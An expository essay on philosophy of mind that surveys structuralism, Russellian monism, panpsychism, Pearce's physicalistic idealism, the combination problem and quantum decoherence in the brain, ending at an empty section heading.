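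There are such descriptions for every way the world might be, and Stoica counts them all equally. The woman can't tell from the inside which of these structures she is, so her memory of the table, like everything else she believes about the world, is no better than a random guess. Since people do know things about the world, he concludes that only the structures in one special description are conscious and that the rest are zombies. Unlike Chalmers's zombies, which live in another possible world, Stoica's would be here now, in the same physical state as we are. *Are observers reducible to structures* (Stoica, 2024) gives the proof in quantum terms and extends it to classical physics, and *Observation as Physication* (2024) uses the result in an interpretation of quantum mechanics.

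A physicalist can most easily reject the rule against appealing to anything but structure. She can say that x is the block's position and X isn't, because X is only a mathematical mixture that we defined. The "brain" in the new quantities would then not be made of parts that sit in places and push on one another, so it wouldn't be a duplicate of a brain. This resembles Lewis's appeal to natural relations in answer to Newman. Stoica anticipates the complaint that his physicalism is a straw man, and answers that anyone who needs an objectively preferred set of observables has broken his rule and so isn't a physicalist. But most physicalists never accepted the rule. They think the world is made of physical things, and that having real positions is part of being physical.

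Even if something beyond structure must single out the real observables, that thing need not be experience. Because the special description is the one whose observers are conscious, Stoica infers that it is experience, and he concludes that all physical properties rest on something sentient. A physicalist could reply that those observers are conscious because only that description contains real brains.

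A physicalist who accepts the rule can still deny that every description deserves equal weight, although Stoica thinks that any other weighting would tacitly assume a preferred description. Or she can say that the woman knows about the table because the table caused her memory, whatever is true of her copies. The argument also needs a technical check, because a change of observables that preserves the laws can't change a state's energy, so the two states of the universe must have the same energy. Stoica relies on a lemma from another of his papers to show that the change he needs exists, though he adds that the argument would also work with changes that don't preserve the laws.

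Stoica lists integrated information theory, functionalism, illusionism, Rovelli's relational physics and Tegmark's hypothesis among the views his theorem refutes. The theorem is most effective against Tegmark and against those ontic structural realists who allow nothing but relations, since they can't easily say what makes one description of the world the real one. It is much less effective against functionalists who take causal relations between ordinary physical things for granted.

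### Five ways to connect structure and quality

Williams's toy world, in which crowded cells turn red, illustrates one of five ways he thinks structure and quality could be related. In the table, S is the set of structural states, Q is the set of qualities, and an arrow means that each member of one set determines a member of the other.

| Type | What fixes the next state | Map between S and Q | Views Williams connects with it |
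|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Structure alone | None | Functionalism, and views on which quality is an illusion |
| Structurally determined | Structure alone | S → Q | Emergentism, and some panpsychism |
| Qualitatively determined | Quality alone | Q → S, in some cases | Idealism |
| Mixed | Both together | Neither fixes the other | Dualism, and some neutral monism |
| Equivalent | Either one | S → Q and Q → S, each reversing the other | Russellian and other neutral monism |

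In a mixed world, a red cell might need exactly two neighbours to survive, while a blue cell needs at least two blue neighbours. Nobody could predict such a world from a black-and-white picture, so if our world were like this, scientists could in principle find physical events that physical laws don't account for. For an equivalent world, Williams returns to the Game of Life and gives each cell one of 512 colours to encode which of the nine cells in its block are on. Someone who saw only the colours could run the world as well as someone who saw only the pattern.

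Williams divides structurally determined worlds further. He calls the view emergentist if some structures have no quality and panpsychist if every structure has one. In both cases, the qualities have no effect on what happens.

Williams also measures how much knowing the structure reduces uncertainty about the quality, and vice versa. Suppose that a brain has three equally likely states, two of which taste bitter and one sweet. Knowing the state settles the taste, so structure scores 1. The uncertainty about the state is initially about 1.58 bits. Once the taste is known, an average of 0.67 bits remains, because two times out of three the taste is bitter and two states are still possible. Learning the taste therefore removes about 58% of the uncertainty, so quality scores 0.58.

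A score of 1 for structure means that structure tracks experience. The laboratory's random codes for tastes would also score 1, so the measure can't distinguish a description that matches experience from one that merely tracks it, and it has no bearing on entailment. It also can't separate theories that agree about which states go with which qualities. If every quality went with exactly one structure, both scores would be 1 whether quality was identical to structure, as Tononi thinks, or separate from it and tied to it by laws of nature. Williams puts integrated information theory in the structurally determined class, where qualities do nothing, but Tononi would reject this because he identifies quality with structure. Williams's list has no separate place for the view that quality is structure, though he doesn't claim to have proved the list complete.

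Williams finds the equivalent type the most attractive, and gives a version based on Russell. In it, the world is a network of events with arrows from causes to effects. Grouping the arrows by where they start shows how events act on one another, which Williams takes as the structural side. Grouping them by where they end shows what reaches each event, which he takes as a set of perspectives and so as the qualitative side. Each grouping contains the whole network, so either one is a complete description, but both consist only of events and arrows. Someone who knew only the arrows arriving at an event would know which other events affect it, and Williams needs a further assumption to get from there to how anything looks or tastes.

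## Panpsychism: experience as what the equations are about

Williams's map of causes and effects does not specify what its events are. Panpsychists propose that these events are experiences. If this is right, physicists have been describing experience, because experience is what has mass and charge and obeys the equations.

### From the brain to the rest of matter

The argument for this proposal starts from the claim that physicists describe how matter behaves but leave open what it is in itself. Our own experience is the one thing each of us knows as it is in itself, and it belongs to a physical thing, the brain. So the simplest guess is that other matter has the same general sort of intrinsic nature.

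In *Real materialism*, Strawson (2002) defends the second step by saying that "the having is the knowing". Someone with a toothache knows what the ache is like without using an instrument, but she can learn about the nerve in her tooth only from its effects on other things, such as an electrode. Strawson allows that people make mistakes about their own experiences, even about how they feel, but thinks they are still acquainted with something real. Illusionists reject the second step because they think the quality only seems to be there.

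Eddington got from the second step to the third by considering his own brain. Instruments attached to his head would give pointer readings, as the weighing machine did for the elephant. He knew nothing about the elephant's inner nature, but he was having the thoughts that went with the readings from his brain. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore claims an insight into his brain "not limited to the evidence of the pointer readings". He expected whatever lies behind other readings to be continuous with what lies behind these, though without always having the "more specialized attributes of consciousness".

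Strawson starts from materialism to reach the third step. Materialists hold that everything concrete is physical. Experiences are concrete, so a consistent materialist has to count them as physical, and contrasting the mental with the physical is then like contrasting cows with animals. Strawson uses "physical" for whatever the world consists of, and he thinks physicists have discovered only some things about it, so he isn't claiming that they can describe everything about an experience. In his view, nothing we know about matter makes it puzzling that a brain has experiences.

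In 2002 Strawson accepted that matter has a non-experiential side too, though he called this "at best an assumption". He later became a panpsychist and argued that experience can't emerge from something wholly non-experiential, so it must already exist in the smallest parts of the brain. In *Are electrons conscious?* (Oxford University Press), Goff says he doesn't rely on this argument because it isn't obvious that panpsychists can explain human experience better than their rivals. Even if every particle in a brain has a little experience, nobody has explained how trillions of tiny minds could form one big mind.

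Goff prefers an argument from simplicity. If physicists don't describe intrinsic natures, their failure to mention the experience of electrons is no evidence against it. All we know about intrinsic natures is that the matter in brains has one that involves experience. It would be more complicated to suppose that everything else has a second, unknown sort of nature. Goff compares this with special relativity, which physicists prefer to Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory because it is simpler, although the two make the same predictions.

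One difficulty is that the brain is a poor sample of matter in general. A brain in dreamless sleep contains nearly the same matter as it does when awake, but the sleeper apparently feels nothing. We therefore know from our own case the nature of only some brain activity at some times. Goff can say that the sleeper's particles still have their own tiny experiences, but that claim is part of the guess and can't be used as evidence for it.

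Zvi Herzig raised another difficulty in a comment on Goff's article. If all matter has experience, nearly all experiences belong to things that aren't alive, so it seems a strange coincidence that the only ones we know belong to living things. Goff replied that he didn't see the problem, since living things are part of "everywhere". A better reply is that only something with memory and language could ask the question, so whoever asks it will have the experience of a living creature, however many other experiences there are.

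Simplicity also gives less support to panpsychism than Goff suggests, because a rival view is about as simple. On that view, all matter has one sort of intrinsic nature, which isn't experience but makes up experience in a working brain.

### Experiences, or things that make them up

Russellian monists disagree about what the intrinsic natures are, and the main versions of the view are these:

- *Russellian panpsychism*: the natures are experiences, so being an electron feels like something.
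- *Russellian panprotopsychism*: there is nothing it is like to have any one of these natures, but together, in the right arrangement, they constitute experience.
- *Russellian physicalism*: the natures are physical properties that physicists' structural descriptions leave out. This is usually a form of panprotopsychism.

Ordinary physicalists also think that things without experience, such as atoms, make up experience when arranged in the right way. To distinguish panprotopsychism from this view, Chalmers puts two conditions on protophenomenal properties, the natures that panprotopsychists believe in. These properties must not be structural, and someone who knew all the truths about them and about structure must be able to work out the truths about experience.

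The second condition is a claim of entailment, and it leads to the revenge objection. Russellian monists argue that Mary couldn't deduce what red looks like from her black-and-white lessons on structure. Strawson and Goff ask why she should do any better with black-and-white lessons on protophenomenal properties. Alter replies that the colourless language of science can convey every structural truth but perhaps not every protophenomenal truth, so Mary might not be able to learn them all in her room.

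Alter's reply answers the objection, but it makes the properties hard to identify. Pereboom has suggested candidates for physical intrinsic natures, including Aristotelian prime matter, Locke's solidity (whatever makes bodies impenetrable) and causal powers. Mary could apparently learn about any of these in her room and still not know what red looks like. If panprotopsychists propose a property that she can understand there, the revenge objection applies to it. If they don't, "protophenomenal" only means "whatever would account for experience".

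Panpsychists avoid this trouble, since everyone has some idea of what an experience is. In *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, Goff explains what their claim of entailment amounts to. He calls a concept transparent if someone who has it can work out, just by thinking, what it is for a thing to have the property it refers to. "Spherical" is transparent, because a clever enough person could work out that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from the centre. "Water" is opaque, because thinking about the concept doesn't reveal that water is H₂O.

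Suppose, to use philosophy's stock example, that pain is the firing of nerve cells called C-fibres. Goff's Russellian monist thinks the concept "C-fibres firing" is opaque, because it describes the state from outside, while "pain" is transparent, because it reveals what the state is. On this view, if we replaced every opaque concept in brain science with a transparent one, the new description would entail the pain. Most a posteriori physicalists think "pain" is opaque too, so the replacement would not help. The panpsychist's new description would no longer be mathematical, because it would have to use words like "pain", which people understand from having felt something.

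Kind, in *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, distinguishes four versions of Russellian monism, on which the natures are phenomenal, protophenomenal, neutral or physical. She argues that these amount to only two. Choosing between them raises the old question of whether experience is a basic ingredient of the world, so she thinks we are back where we started. Alter and Coleman (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, answer that her challenge isn't insurmountable. The usual reply is that Russellian monism was never meant to settle that question, only to offer a better framework for discussing it. Kind seems right that the question stays open. But panpsychists and panprotopsychists agree, unlike functionalists, that nobody could work out what an experience is like from the equations alone.

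Russellian monism would survive even if physics turned out to describe more than structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alter and Pereboom argue that Russellian monists need only two claims: there are intrinsic natures underlying the structure that physicists describe, and these natures are relevant to consciousness. A physical theory that described the intrinsic nature of charge would be consistent with both claims, and Russellian physicalists might welcome it. Objections to structuralism about physics therefore don't refute Russellian monism, but they may weaken the four-step argument for it, which starts from what physicists leave open. If physicists could describe the intrinsic nature of an electron, we could consult them instead of guessing from our own case.

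### Pearce's physicalistic idealism

In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce defends a view he calls physicalistic idealism, which holds that reality is fundamentally experiential and that the equations of physics and their solutions describe the natural world exhaustively. He takes these equations to describe a single quantum state of the whole universe, the universal wavefunction, which changes continuously and never collapses. On his view, everything that happens is part of this change.

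Pearce holds that there is only experience and that physics is a way of describing it. He doesn't regard himself as a panpsychist, because he takes panpsychists to say that matter has experiential properties in addition to its physical ones. Vinding, in *“The Physical” and Consciousness*, illustrates this idea with your right ear. You can touch it, look at it in a mirror, poke it and listen, or measure its temperature. Each gives you a description of the same ear, but none reveals what the ear is in itself. Likewise, the physical description of your brain is one description of something that is, in itself, your conscious mind. Goff's Russellian monist also says that mass just is a form of experience or of something that makes up experience, so the panpsychist version of this view is very close to Pearce's.

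Vinding adds that someone who denies intrinsic natures is like a reader who believes in the text of a book but not in the paper, because all our knowledge of physics takes place in somebody's experience. But this shows only that physicists have experiences. An astronomer's knowledge of Mars also takes place in experience, and it doesn't follow that Mars consists of experience.

Pearce says that the equations describe the world exhaustively, but also that physics does not describe the intrinsic nature of the physical, which he calls the "fire" in the equations. These claims seem to conflict, but they are consistent if "exhaustive" means that every difference in experience corresponds to a difference in the solutions to the equations. This reading follows from his more detailed claims if the world consists of experience. He holds that no "element of reality" is missing from the mathematics,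 and that every mathematical property of the wavefunction, except its overall phase, corresponds to some property of the world.

Pearce also uses this idea to answer Chalmers's worry that a few kinds of particle could supply only a few kinds of simple quality. He thinks that fields are more basic than particles, and that their many different values correspond to many different qualities.

He doesn't claim entailment, and he admits that we don't know how to "read off" the qualities from the fields, because we have no cosmic Rosetta Stone. Scholars could use the real Rosetta Stone to decipher hieroglyphs because it also had the text in Greek, which they could read. A cosmic one would pair field values with qualities that people already knew from experience. It would be like the laboratory's key to its random codes for tastes. Someone who had never tasted anything bitter couldn't learn from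 it what bitterness is like.

Pearce's view seems to require a match between mind and brain. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, Vinding and Pearce agree that if mind and brain are one thing under two descriptions, a unified mind needs a unified physical state. This is why Pearce looks for quantum states that span many nerve cells.

An imaginary world shows how a description can be exhaustive in Pearce's sense without conveying any quality. The world contains only the experience of a hum that swells and fades. Let x be how far its loudness is above or below the average, and suppose that x'' = −100x, the same equation that describes the block on a spring and the electrical circuit. Here the equation describes only an experience. A physicist who knew the equation, and knew that the hum began at its loudest, could predict every change in the hum,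 including exactly when it would next be loudest.

She would know something true about what this experience is like, namely its rhythm, because every change in the hum's loudness is a change in x. But the same equation would hold if the world contained a glow that brightened and dimmed, or an itch that came and went, and she couldn't tell from it which of the three she was describing. So a panpsychist can say that physics describes the structure of experience and still agree that it leaves out how the experience feels. The real world has far more structure than a single hum, which might leave fewer ways to swap one quality for another, but Pearce doesn't argue that it leaves none.

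### Whether the feeling does any work

A woman touches a hot pan, and her hand jerks back. In principle, scientists could trace the physical causes from her skin to her muscles. If her pain is something over and above these causes, as dualists think, it seems to play no part in moving her hand. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this into the exclusion argument against dualism. Russellian monists reply that the pain is the intrinsic nature of the physical cause, or at least consists of the intrinsic natures of that cause's parts, so the two don't compete.

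*The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation* (Howell 2014) argues that the problem comes back in a new form. Suppose that felt redness grounds negative charge. Howell imagines a world with different laws, in which felt greenness grounds negative charge and felt redness grounds something else. He then imagines a world whose laws treat the two qualities alike, so that things with either quality behave as electrons do. In that world, things that feel different behave in the same way, so Howell concludes that how they feel is not why they behave that way. Similarly, a red key and a green key may open the same lock because of their shape, not their color.

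The keys, however, have a shape as well as a colour, and the shape opens the lock. On the Russellian view, the red electrons need no further property besides their redness to repel each other. They have what Howell calls a causal profile, but this seems to be just a summary of their effects, not another cause. Redness may cause the repulsion in one case and greenness in the other, just as either a spark or a blow can set off an explosive.

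The possibility of different laws doesn't show that a quality is idle either. Striking a match can cause it to light even if there could be a world where matches never light. Alter and Coleman, among others, reply this way, and in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* (2019) they call the objection the integration-failure argument.

Other Russellian monists, including the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, deny that the link between a quality and what it does could have been different. Pain may be the best example, since trying to escape seems to be part of what it is to feel pain. Howell thinks any way out of his problem will help Russellian monism's rivals just as much. For example, if Russellian monists can assert a necessary link that nobody knows how to deduce, it is hard to see why ordinary physicalists can't assert one between brain states and feelings.

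The philosopher William Robinson raises a different problem. Even if the tiny natures in the woman's brain have effects, it doesn't follow that her pain does. Defenders reply that the same puzzle arises for everything with parts. When a cricket ball breaks a window, its atoms seem to cause all the damage, but few people conclude that the ball did nothing. This is a good reply if the pain consists of the tiny natures as the ball consists of atoms, but critics of panpsychism find that claim the hardest to understand.

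The physicist Sean Carroll objects that panpsychists would have to rewrite physics. As Goff and Moran explain, he appeals to the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity, and which covers the basic physics in brains without referring to consciousness. The physicists Marina Cortês, Lee Smolin and Clelia Verde agree that physics must be rewritten, and offer an interpretation of fundamental physics in which qualia play a basic part. Most Russellian monists don't want to change the physics, so they face a dilemma. If experience makes particles behave differently from how the Core Theory predicts, the theory is wrong about brains, and there is no good evidence that it is. If experience makes no difference to how particles behave, it seems to be an unnecessary addition.

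Russellian monists reject the word "addition" because they think experience is what does the moving when particles move. In their view, particles wouldn't move as they do without an intrinsic nature. An engineer can use an equation to predict how a wave will travel down a canal without knowing what the water consists of, but the water is still what moves.

This answers the charge that experience does nothing, but not the charge that panpsychism explains nothing about behaviour. A physicist who became a panpsychist would make the same predictions as before. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects panpsychism partly because it is untestable. Goff would say that the evidence is experience itself, which the Core Theory doesn't mention and which nobody has deduced from it. Carroll thinks that consciousness is an emergent property of certain complex systems, so he doesn't expect any fact to be left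 over for panpsychists to explain. Whether the dilemma is serious therefore depends mainly on whether structure and dynamics are sufficient for experience.

### Same physics, different feelings

Morris uses the term "swapped inscrutables" for a case in which a world has the same particles, equations and history as ours but different intrinsic natures. A man there would drink coffee and behave just as he would here, but his coffee might taste as honey does to us, or he might taste nothing at all. If such a world is possible, physics tracks experience only in worlds where the same natures go with the same structure.

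Morris uses such cases against the philosopher Barbara Montero, who argues that Russellian physicalism is a genuine form of physicalism. Montero thinks physicalists should be suspicious of a property that exists specially to produce experience. She accepts the Russellian's intrinsic natures because they underlie everything, including rocks. Morris replies that if the same structure could have had other natures, or none, then the actual natures aren't needed for the structure. If particles could have moved in the same way without them, he argues, God's only reason for creating them would have been to produce experience.

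Russellian monists can deny that any other natures could have this structure. Then a physical duplicate of the coffee drinker would have to taste what he tastes, and physics would track experience in every possible case. But structural zombies would also be impossible, and Russellian monists would have to explain why, even though we seem able to imagine them. They ask ordinary physicalists for the same kind of explanation.

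If swapping is possible, what people say may not match what they experience. The man whose coffee tastes like honey calls it bitter, and he would insist that no equation could convey the taste. Chan (2020), in *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*, considers a related paradox for epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have no effects and so must accept that their experiences play no part in causing their own claims about experience. Chalmers and the philosopher William Seager have argued that Russellian monism avoids this paradox, and Chan argues against their defences. Russellian monists can at least say that the taste, or whatever makes it up, helps to cause the man's words. They have more trouble explaining why people's words and actions suit what they feel.

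### Why feelings fit behaviour

Burns hurt, and people pull away from them. Food usually tastes good to hungry people, and they eat it. Evolution favors animals that pull away from fire because they live longer, but their survival depends on what they do. If the intrinsic natures of physical states could be swapped without changing behavior, animals could have pulled away just as fast from burns that felt delightful, and evolution alone would not explain why burns hurt.

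Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, asks when natural selection on bodies can shape feelings. Suppose we could measure how strongly each animal's nerves respond to a burn, how much pain it feels and how many offspring it has. Williams defines the fidelity of the link between nerves and pain as the square root of the share of the variation in pain that the nerve response accounts for. If the nerve response accounts for a quarter of the variation, the fidelity is 0.5. He derives that the correlation between pain and number of offspring can't be greater than the fidelity, as long as the rest of the variation in pain is unrelated to number of offspring. If the fidelity is zero, selection can improve the nerves over many generations while the feelings drift at random, and Williams found the same pattern in simulations.

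He also states a stricter limit, the fidelity multiplied by the correlation between the nerve response and offspring. This is correct if pain increases linearly with the nerve response, but not in general. Suppose animals do best and feel most comfortable at a moderate body temperature, and equally many are too hot and too cold. Temperature then has no overall correlation with offspring, so the stricter limit implies that comfort has none either. In fact, the most comfortable animals have the most offspring.

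Williams's main result shows how selection could favour some feelings over others without acting on them directly, but it doesn't explain why the favoured feelings are the appropriate ones. Suppose pain and pleasure were reversed, so that every nerve response that now comes with agony came with equally intense pleasure. People would still scream and pull their hands from the fire, while feeling pleasure. Selection would work just as well, because the reversed feelings would track nerve responses with the same fidelity as the real ones. Tracking alone therefore doesn't rule out the reversal.

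Panpsychists can rule it out if pain by its own nature makes a creature try to get away, because then delight couldn't play the same role. This would also answer Howell, since the feeling would have its effects because of how it feels. But on this view the simple qualities of particles should also account for what particles do. Two electrons repel each other with a quarter of the force when the distance between them doubles, and it is hard to think of a feeling that would naturally produce exactly that. The woman's hand moves because of what the particles in her body do, so panpsychists would also have to explain how qualities suited to the motions of particles combine into a pain suited to the motion of a hand.

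## Whether the brain's physical structure matches the structure of experience

If experience is what has mass and charge, it should have the structure that physicists describe. This works in the imaginary world that contains only a hum, where the loudness rises and falls exactly as x does. In our world, mass varies along a single dimension, so whatever quality plays the role of mass should too. Enough such qualities, arranged like the particles in a brain, should have the structure of a brain.

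Human experience doesn't seem to have that structure. Suppose a woman stands so close to a plain red wall that it fills her view. She sees one smooth expanse of red. Her brain contains about 86 billion separate nerve cells, and Pearce puts the gap between two of them at 20 to 40 nanometres for a typical chemical junction. The cells are made of molecules, which are made of atoms, and no part of her brain turns red when she looks at the wall. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, calls this the grain problem and traces it to Grover Maxwell and Michael Lockwood. If her experience consists of a vast number of tiny ones, it is hard to see why she doesn't experience "an enormous jagged array of distinct qualities".

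### Chalmers's mismatch argument

The grain problem is one case of a wider mismatch. Chalmers counts as structure both the arrangement within a thing, such as the layout of the visual field, and the range of states the thing can be in. Colours vary in three ways at once (hue, saturation and brightness), while mass varies in only one. He sets out four claims that each look true but seem inconsistent together:

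- The experiences of particles have the same structure as the particles' physical properties.
- The structure of human experience results from the structure of the particles' experiences.
- The structure of the brain results from the structure of its particles.
- Human experience and the brain do not have the same structure.

A Russellian panpsychist seems committed to the claim about particles. She could reject it by supposing that particles' experiences have extra structure. For example, being aware of a degree of redness may involve a relation between a subject and a quality, while having a degree of mass involves no such relation. Chalmers doubts that this could account for such a large difference. The extra structure would also mean that the equations of physics leave out part of the structure of experience as well as its quality.

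One candidate for a brain structure that matches the visual field is the map of the field in the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells mostly respond to neighbouring points. But the map is split into two halves, one in each hemisphere, and the centre of gaze takes up a disproportionately large part of it. A person looking at a wall sees one wall with no seam. Stoljar has suggested that the spatial layout belongs only to what the experience represents, not to the experience itself. Chalmers replies that experiences themselves still have a structure that needs explaining, because the experience of one shade of red is more like the experience of another red than like the experience of green.

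### One brain, many descriptions

Chalmers thinks the best reply is that "the structure of the brain" is ambiguous. It can mean just the arrangement of mass, charge and so on in space and time, or any structure that results from this arrangement, including chemical, biological and computational structure.

A computer's memory shows the difference. Suppose it stores a picture of twelve dots, in four rows of three, as a line of twelve numbers. Counting from zero, the dot in row r and column c goes in place 3r + c. A dot and the one directly below it are therefore three places apart in the memory, and nothing in the chip needs to have the shape of the picture. But the rule preserves which dots are above, below and beside each other. In the same way, the woman's visual field might match the information her brain carries about the wall, wherever the cells that carry it are. Chalmers proposed something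 like this in *The Conscious Mind*, and he still thinks it may be the only workable answer for a panpsychist.

However, the same twelve numbers could also store a picture with three rows of four, by the rule 4r + c, or a tune of twelve notes. Presumably one reading is correct because of how the rest of the machine uses the numbers, for instance to light up a screen. As with Newman's objection, someone has to specify which relations count.

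A brain also has many correct descriptions. A physicist can describe it as particles or fields, a biologist as firing nerve cells, and a computer scientist as a computation. These descriptions have different structures, so a panpsychist must choose which structure corresponds to the woman's experience. If they all correspond to experiences, there are many experiences in her head, and the panpsychist must explain why she reports the one that matches the information.

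Matching experience to informational structure is awkward for a Russellian panpsychist, who proposes that experience is the intrinsic nature of what is physically basic. Chalmers points out that informational structure is derivative and "somewhat arbitrary" from the point of view of physics. A brain's mass results from the masses of its particles, so one would expect the natures behind those masses to combine in the same way and produce an experience with the structure of mass. A law of nature could connect experience with information instead, but then the woman's experience would no longer consist of her particles' experiences. Integrated information theory has its own rule for choosing a level, and *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* argues that the two views are incompatible as they stand, mainly because of what it calls the coarse-graining problem.

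### James's twelve men

Even a perfect match of structure wouldn't guarantee that anybody experiences the whole. Suppose each spectator in a stadium holds up a coloured card, and together the cards match the pattern of a flag. Each spectator still sees only one card.

William James made a similar point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagines twelve men standing in a row, each thinking as hard as he can of one word of a sentence, and says that "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". He argues that a hundred feelings packed together would likewise each remain what they were, unaware of the others. If the group did have a feeling of its own, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could deduce from the rest. The philosopher William Seager named the combination problem in 1995, and Chalmers calls James's part of it the subject-summing problem.

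The mismatch and subject-summing problems are separate. If the woman's whole experience belonged to a single quark in her brain, panpsychists would have no subjects to add up, but a quark seems far too simple to have the structure of her visual field. In the stadium, the structure is right, but no subject experiences the whole.

Chalmers turns James's point into an argument like the zombie argument. It seems coherent to imagine all the particles of a brain, with their physical properties and their tiny experiences, but no further subject of experience. If that is possible, the tiny experiences don't add up to a human one. Panpsychists who use zombies against physicalism can't easily dismiss this argument. But we know so little about what a particle's experience would be like that it is hard to be confident about what follows from it. Chalmers makes the same point about a related case, in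 which Mary learns in her room what it is like to be a quark and still seems unable to work out what red is like.

Goff has suggested that a special relation between subjects bonds them into a new one. One candidate for this relation is being experienced together. Physicists describe distance only by its structure, so the bonding relation could be the intrinsic nature of distance. If the relation passes along from each thing to the next, the whole universe forms one subject, because everything in it is at some distance from everything else. If it doesn't, each pair of particles may form its own subject, and a thousand particles would give 499,500 of them. Chalmers still thinks bonding is one of the more promising approaches, but nobody has found a basic physical relation that holds throughout a person's brain but not beyond it.

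Other panpsychists hold that laws of nature create a new subject when particles come together in the right way. This avoids James's problem, but the new subject's pain would compete with the physical causes of her hand's movement, as it does for dualists. Panprotopsychists don't have to combine tiny subjects, but they have to explain how things without experience could form a subject, and they also face the mismatch problem.

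### Structure that introspection misses

The woman's experience may be as fine-grained as her brain without her noticing. Leibniz suggested something similar in 1684. He held that when we see green in a mixture of fine yellow and blue powders, we are really sensing yellow and blue without noticing it. Pereboom has also argued that introspection may misrepresent experience. Similarly, a person who eats curry for the first time may notice only one flavour, while an experienced cook picks out the cumin, coriander and ginger. If the beginner's experience contained these flavours all along, it had more structure than she could find in it.

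But overlooking detail can only simplify a structure. If we left most of the detail out of an accurate map of the brain, we would have a vaguer map of the brain, not a wall with a left and a right side or a colour that can vary in three ways. And even if the red is really grainy, the panpsychist still has to explain how a collection of tiny experiences comes to seem smooth.

This answer also weakens the argument for panpsychism that starts from the claim that we know our own experience as it is in itself. Roelofs (2020) treats this conflict with what introspection reveals as a separate part of the combination problem. Chalmers proposes that introspection could reveal what a quality is without revealing what makes it up on a particular occasion. This is coherent, but ordinary physicalists can similarly say that introspection reveals how pain feels without revealing that nerve cells make it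 up.

### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

Other panpsychists look to quantum mechanics for a physical state that is a single thing in its own right. The electron with 0.6 for spin up and 0.8 for spin down is in a superposition of the two, which differs from being secretly up or down because the relative sign of the numbers affects measurements. Two particles are entangled when the pair has a definite quantum state but neither particle has one of its own, as in the singlet state. Decoherence happens when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. If a passing molecule's path comes to depend on whether the electron's spin is up or down, measurements of the electron alone no longer reveal the relative sign, and the 98% chance of one horizontal result falls to 50%. The superposition now belongs to the electron and the molecule together, and once many molecules are involved,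 nobody can recover it in practice.

### Pearce's conjecture and Tegmark's estimate

Pearce thinks a unified mind needs a unified physical state, and he tells Vinding that only coherent quantum states are unified in the right way. He argues that each is a single thing rather than a collection of separate parts.

Different nerve cells respond to colours, edges and movement, and neuroscientists find that those responding to the same object fire together. Pearce thinks that timing can't join the cells' tiny experiences into one, just as pricking many people with pins at once wouldn't create one giant mind in pain. He conjectures that what looks like simultaneous firing is really a rapid series of superpositions involving all those cells, and that each superposition is one bound experience. On his view, the brain's structure seems not to match the structure of experience only because our instruments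 resolve milliseconds, while the superpositions last less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

In Qualia Computing's *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”* (2016), Pearce accepts that almost no scientifically informed person would take the conjecture seriously, and gives decoherence as the reason. The standard estimate comes from Tegmark's *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). According to physicist Henry Stapp's *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, Tegmark found that quantum coherence in the relevant brain structures would disappear in 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A nerve cell takes about a millisecond to fire, at least ten billion times longer. Tegmark concluded that classical physics is enough to explain how mind and brain are connected.

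One of Tegmark's targets was a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who hold that experience occurs when superpositions collapse in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells (Scientific American, *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness*). In 2002, Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated the figure for microtubules and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) argues that their criticism of Tegmark relied on a mistake about temperature.

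Stapp replied that decoherence doesn't threaten his theory, in which thoughts influence the brain. Another of his papers, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, has the same title as Tegmark's and gives decoherence a constructive role. In *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, Kurita accepts that neural networks can't be quantum computers, but argues that decoherence is necessary but not sufficient for classical behaviour. Neither reply defends theories that require long-lasting coherence.

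Pearce accepts Tegmark's figures but rejects his conclusion. He proposes that our experience runs at between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ frames per second, and that we don't notice the gaps, just as we don't notice them in a film at 24 frames per second. But a film looks continuous because the viewer's brain blends the frames. On Pearce's view, each frame is a whole experience, and there is no slower process to blend them. He claims only that experience is unified at each moment, not over time, so the felt flow of a tune would have to fit within a single frame.

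It is also unclear whether a superposition would unite the features we experience together. If the cell for red and the cell for round are both firing, each can have its own quantum state, and nothing unites them. They share a single state only if they are entangled, for example in a superposition of "both firing" and "neither firing". Pearce would have to explain why this superposition feels like a red ball when neither cell is firing in one part of it.

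Chalmers adds that the quantum state of a large part of the brain has a very different structure from our experience. Pearce replies that the right comparison is with the many-dimensional space in which the wavefunction evolves, and that no experiment has shown a mismatch there, although nobody has shown a match either.

### Pearce's test

Pearce proposes an experiment. Researchers would grow a network of nerve cells in a dish, train it to recognise various inputs, and record which cells fire together for each one. They would then look for interference, the effect that reveals a superposition. Physicists have observed interference by sending fullerenes, which are molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms, through a grating, and have since done the same with particles of thousands of atoms. A network of living cells is enormously larger, and nobody can cool it to slow decoherence. Pearce distinguishes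 three results:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No interference, or some departure from standard quantum theory | Superpositions break down at this scale, as Penrose expects, and the conjecture is false |
| Interference unrelated to what the network recognises | The superpositions are noise, and Chalmers is right about the mismatch |
| Interference from exactly the cells that fire together | The conjecture has passed its test |

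Either of the first two results would be strong evidence against Pearce's view, and he deserves credit for saying so in advance. The third would astonish most physicists, but it would show only that the cells share a physical state. Cells in a dish can't report whether they also share an experience. A functionalist could accept the result and conclude that brains use quantum effects to process information.

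### Entangled subjects

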